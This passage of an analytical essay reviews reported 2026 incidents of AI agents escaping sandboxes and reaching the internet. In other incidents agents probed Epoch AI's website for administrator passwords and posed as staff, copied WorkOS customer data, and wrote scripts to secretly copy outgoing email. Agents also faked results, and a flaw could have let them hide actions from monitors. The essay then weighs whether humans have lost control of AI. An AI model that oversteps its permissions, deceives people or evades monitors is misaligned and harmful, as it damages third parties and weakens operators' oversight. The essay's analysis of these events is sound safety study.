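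Nobody knows how common such incidents are. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted about 340 reported incidents in the month to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, so the two counts cannot be measuring the same thing. The think tank's count was its highest so far, but this may be partly because people reported more incidents while the Hugging Face attack was in the news.

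### Incidents since October

On 20 October about 40 AI agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath tests. Trajectory Labs, a research company studying how agents handle an impossible task, had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and told them never to give up. *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, published on the Russian technology site andreyex.ru, reports that they tried to obtain administrators' passwords and posed as staff. Epoch AI noticed and set up a channel for them to message its employees, and the agents sent 487 messages in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

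Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents kept working around the restrictions people placed on them, but they had orders never to stop, so the experiment is better evidence of what bad instructions can do than of disobedience.

WorkOS, which provides software tools to developers, discovered on 30 October that someone was copying customer records in bulk from one of its sales tools, and closed public access to the tool the same day. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a security researcher later came forward and said his testing agent had escaped its sandbox. The agent had first got in on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. WorkOS accepts that the researcher meant no harm, though the explanation rests largely on his own account.

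On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public. It cites incidents involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. No court has tested these allegations, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI itself has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the public record was incomplete.

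### Pauses and restarts

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each type of work resume once it met new security rules. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). A few days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

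Anthropic also slowed down, halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

OpenAI's new rules required staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm about it was false. On 20 September an agent in a training run used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. If that is true, and if the alarm had top priority, staff took about four times as long as the rule allowed.

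OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said the exercise had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing.

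Outsiders have not confirmed that the repairs work. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

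OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its permissions. OpenAI found this problem in its own tests before the release, whereas in July it had learned of the danger only after the damage was done.

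### How serious were the incidents?

The known damage from each of these incidents is far below $1.4 billion, the limit that Stix and colleagues set for a *deviation*. The last column below is a judgement about what might have raised each incident by one degree, in most cases to a *bounded* loss of control.

| Incident | Degree | What could have moved it one degree higher |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Deviation | Agents corrupt models that thousands of companies use, or keep running on computers OpenAI cannot reach |
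| Anthropic's four breaches | Deviation | The harmful package spreads through hospitals or banks instead of 15 systems |
| AISI's test runs | Deviation at most | Agents trick people into giving them lasting access to important systems |
| OpenAI's September escape | Deviation | The run goes unnoticed for weeks and agents set up a base outside the company |
| Epoch AI's website | Deviation | Agents get in, then use the site to attack its visitors on a large scale |
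| WorkOS | Deviation | The stolen records open the way into customers' own systems |
| OpenAI's email scripts | None, because the scripts never ran | The agent runs them, which would make it a deviation |

No incident came anywhere near the *strict* degree of loss of control. Russell's phrase "loss of control events" fits the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, which probably covers several of these incidents. Stix and colleagues would not apply the phrase here, because they prefer not to count deviations as loss of control.

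The Hugging Face attack also shows why it matters that Stix and colleagues used one dollar figure for both axes. The attack did modest damage but was surprisingly hard to end. Agents were back online three days after OpenAI cleaned up on 5 July, and on 19 July a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. On a separate scale for persistence, the attack would rank well above Anthropic's breaches, although both count as deviations.

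Their scale measures the harm an incident did, which can be much less than the harm it could have done. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face and used it to look for clues about a test. Agents with the same access but a different aim might have destroyed a great deal. Aviation authorities investigate near misses for this reason.

### Could the operators still stop their systems?

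The same events can also be read as reassuring. When operators decided to end an incident, they succeeded. The agents ran on computers that companies owned and could switch off, and the agents stopped when their runs ended. Much of the swarm disappeared early on 12 July because many runs ended at once. METR doesn't know why they ended, but OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so it can't have been trying to stop it.

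Detection has improved as well. OpenAI took eleven days to notice agents on the internet in July and reportedly took minutes in September. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It already used such monitors in July, but not on these tests. The claim may somewhat overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the attack, and the next incident may look different.

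One objection is that a company can't use its off switch if it doesn't know that anything is wrong. Hugging Face, WorkOS and Epoch AI all had to detect the intruders themselves, and a smaller organisation might not have noticed. Of the three questions that separate reliance from loss of control, operators did worst on the first, whether they notice that something is wrong. They could overrule their systems once they tried, and they could manage without them for a few weeks, with delays to research.

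Repairs have not held up well either. OpenAI's agents got around the July repairs within a day of testing resuming, and an agent escaped again in September after two months of extra security work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

Competition may have shortened the pauses. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative in the AI race when it released Astra. Monitoring also takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, which a less careful rival could save by not monitoring. But OpenAI gave security reasons for each restart, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the race influenced it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against such influence, since a company that thought only about its rivals would probably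 have released it.

Both readings fit the facts because they describe different abilities. In 2026 companies could stop a system they knew was misbehaving, but they often could not tell when a system was misbehaving, and they could not reliably prevent the misbehavior from happening again.

### Has the loss-of-control transition happened?

Humanity has not lost control of its future. Russell describes loss of control as a state in which an AI system achieves its objectives regardless of what people want. The agents in July failed to achieve theirs. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist and lost their access to Hugging Face before OpenAI shut them down. People still had influence over what happened, and by September they were using it to hold back a finished model.

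Gardels's claim that AI has *entered* the transition is harder to refute, because Russell says such transitions are not sharp. If any step towards greater capability counts as entering, AI could have entered years ago. A more useful question is whether operators have tried to stop a system and failed. The closest case came after 5 July, when agents regained everything OpenAI had taken away. But OpenAI was trying to repair a server at the time, not to stop the agents, and it restarted the tests itself.

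Russell also told the conference that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure to its agents. In its account, OpenAI confirms that agents held administrator access to a research cluster but doesn't say how much of its computing that was. So OpenAI temporarily lost control of something important, which is serious but far short of people losing the power to make decisions about AI.

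### Has the earlier transition happened?

Russell's other claim may well be true, but his only evidence is the opinion of people he talks to, who may not be typical. He also says that people in AI companies admit they don't know how to solve the control problem and are "not really even working on it". The second part is too strong, because companies have many people working on the problem, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

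Hubinger supports the first part, though. He wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. His statements still fall short of Russell's claim, because lacking a plan doesn't mean there is too little time to make one.

The incidents make the claim somewhat more plausible. Companies could not reliably contain the models of 2026, and more capable models will be harder to contain. But OpenAI cut its detection time from days to minutes in about two months, which suggests that work can quickly improve some parts of the problem. The agents in July were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, however, and better monitoring of today's agents might not help much with systems that understood the monitors and were trying to deceive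 the people behind them.

Nobody has a good estimate of either length of time, so nobody can say with confidence which is shorter. People can also change both. Suppose they will lose control in six years and need ten to learn how to keep it. They would have passed Russell's earlier transition, but they could still reverse it by slowing AI development for more than four years while research on control continued. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if every company had paused for as long, they would have closed less than 2% of the four-year gap.
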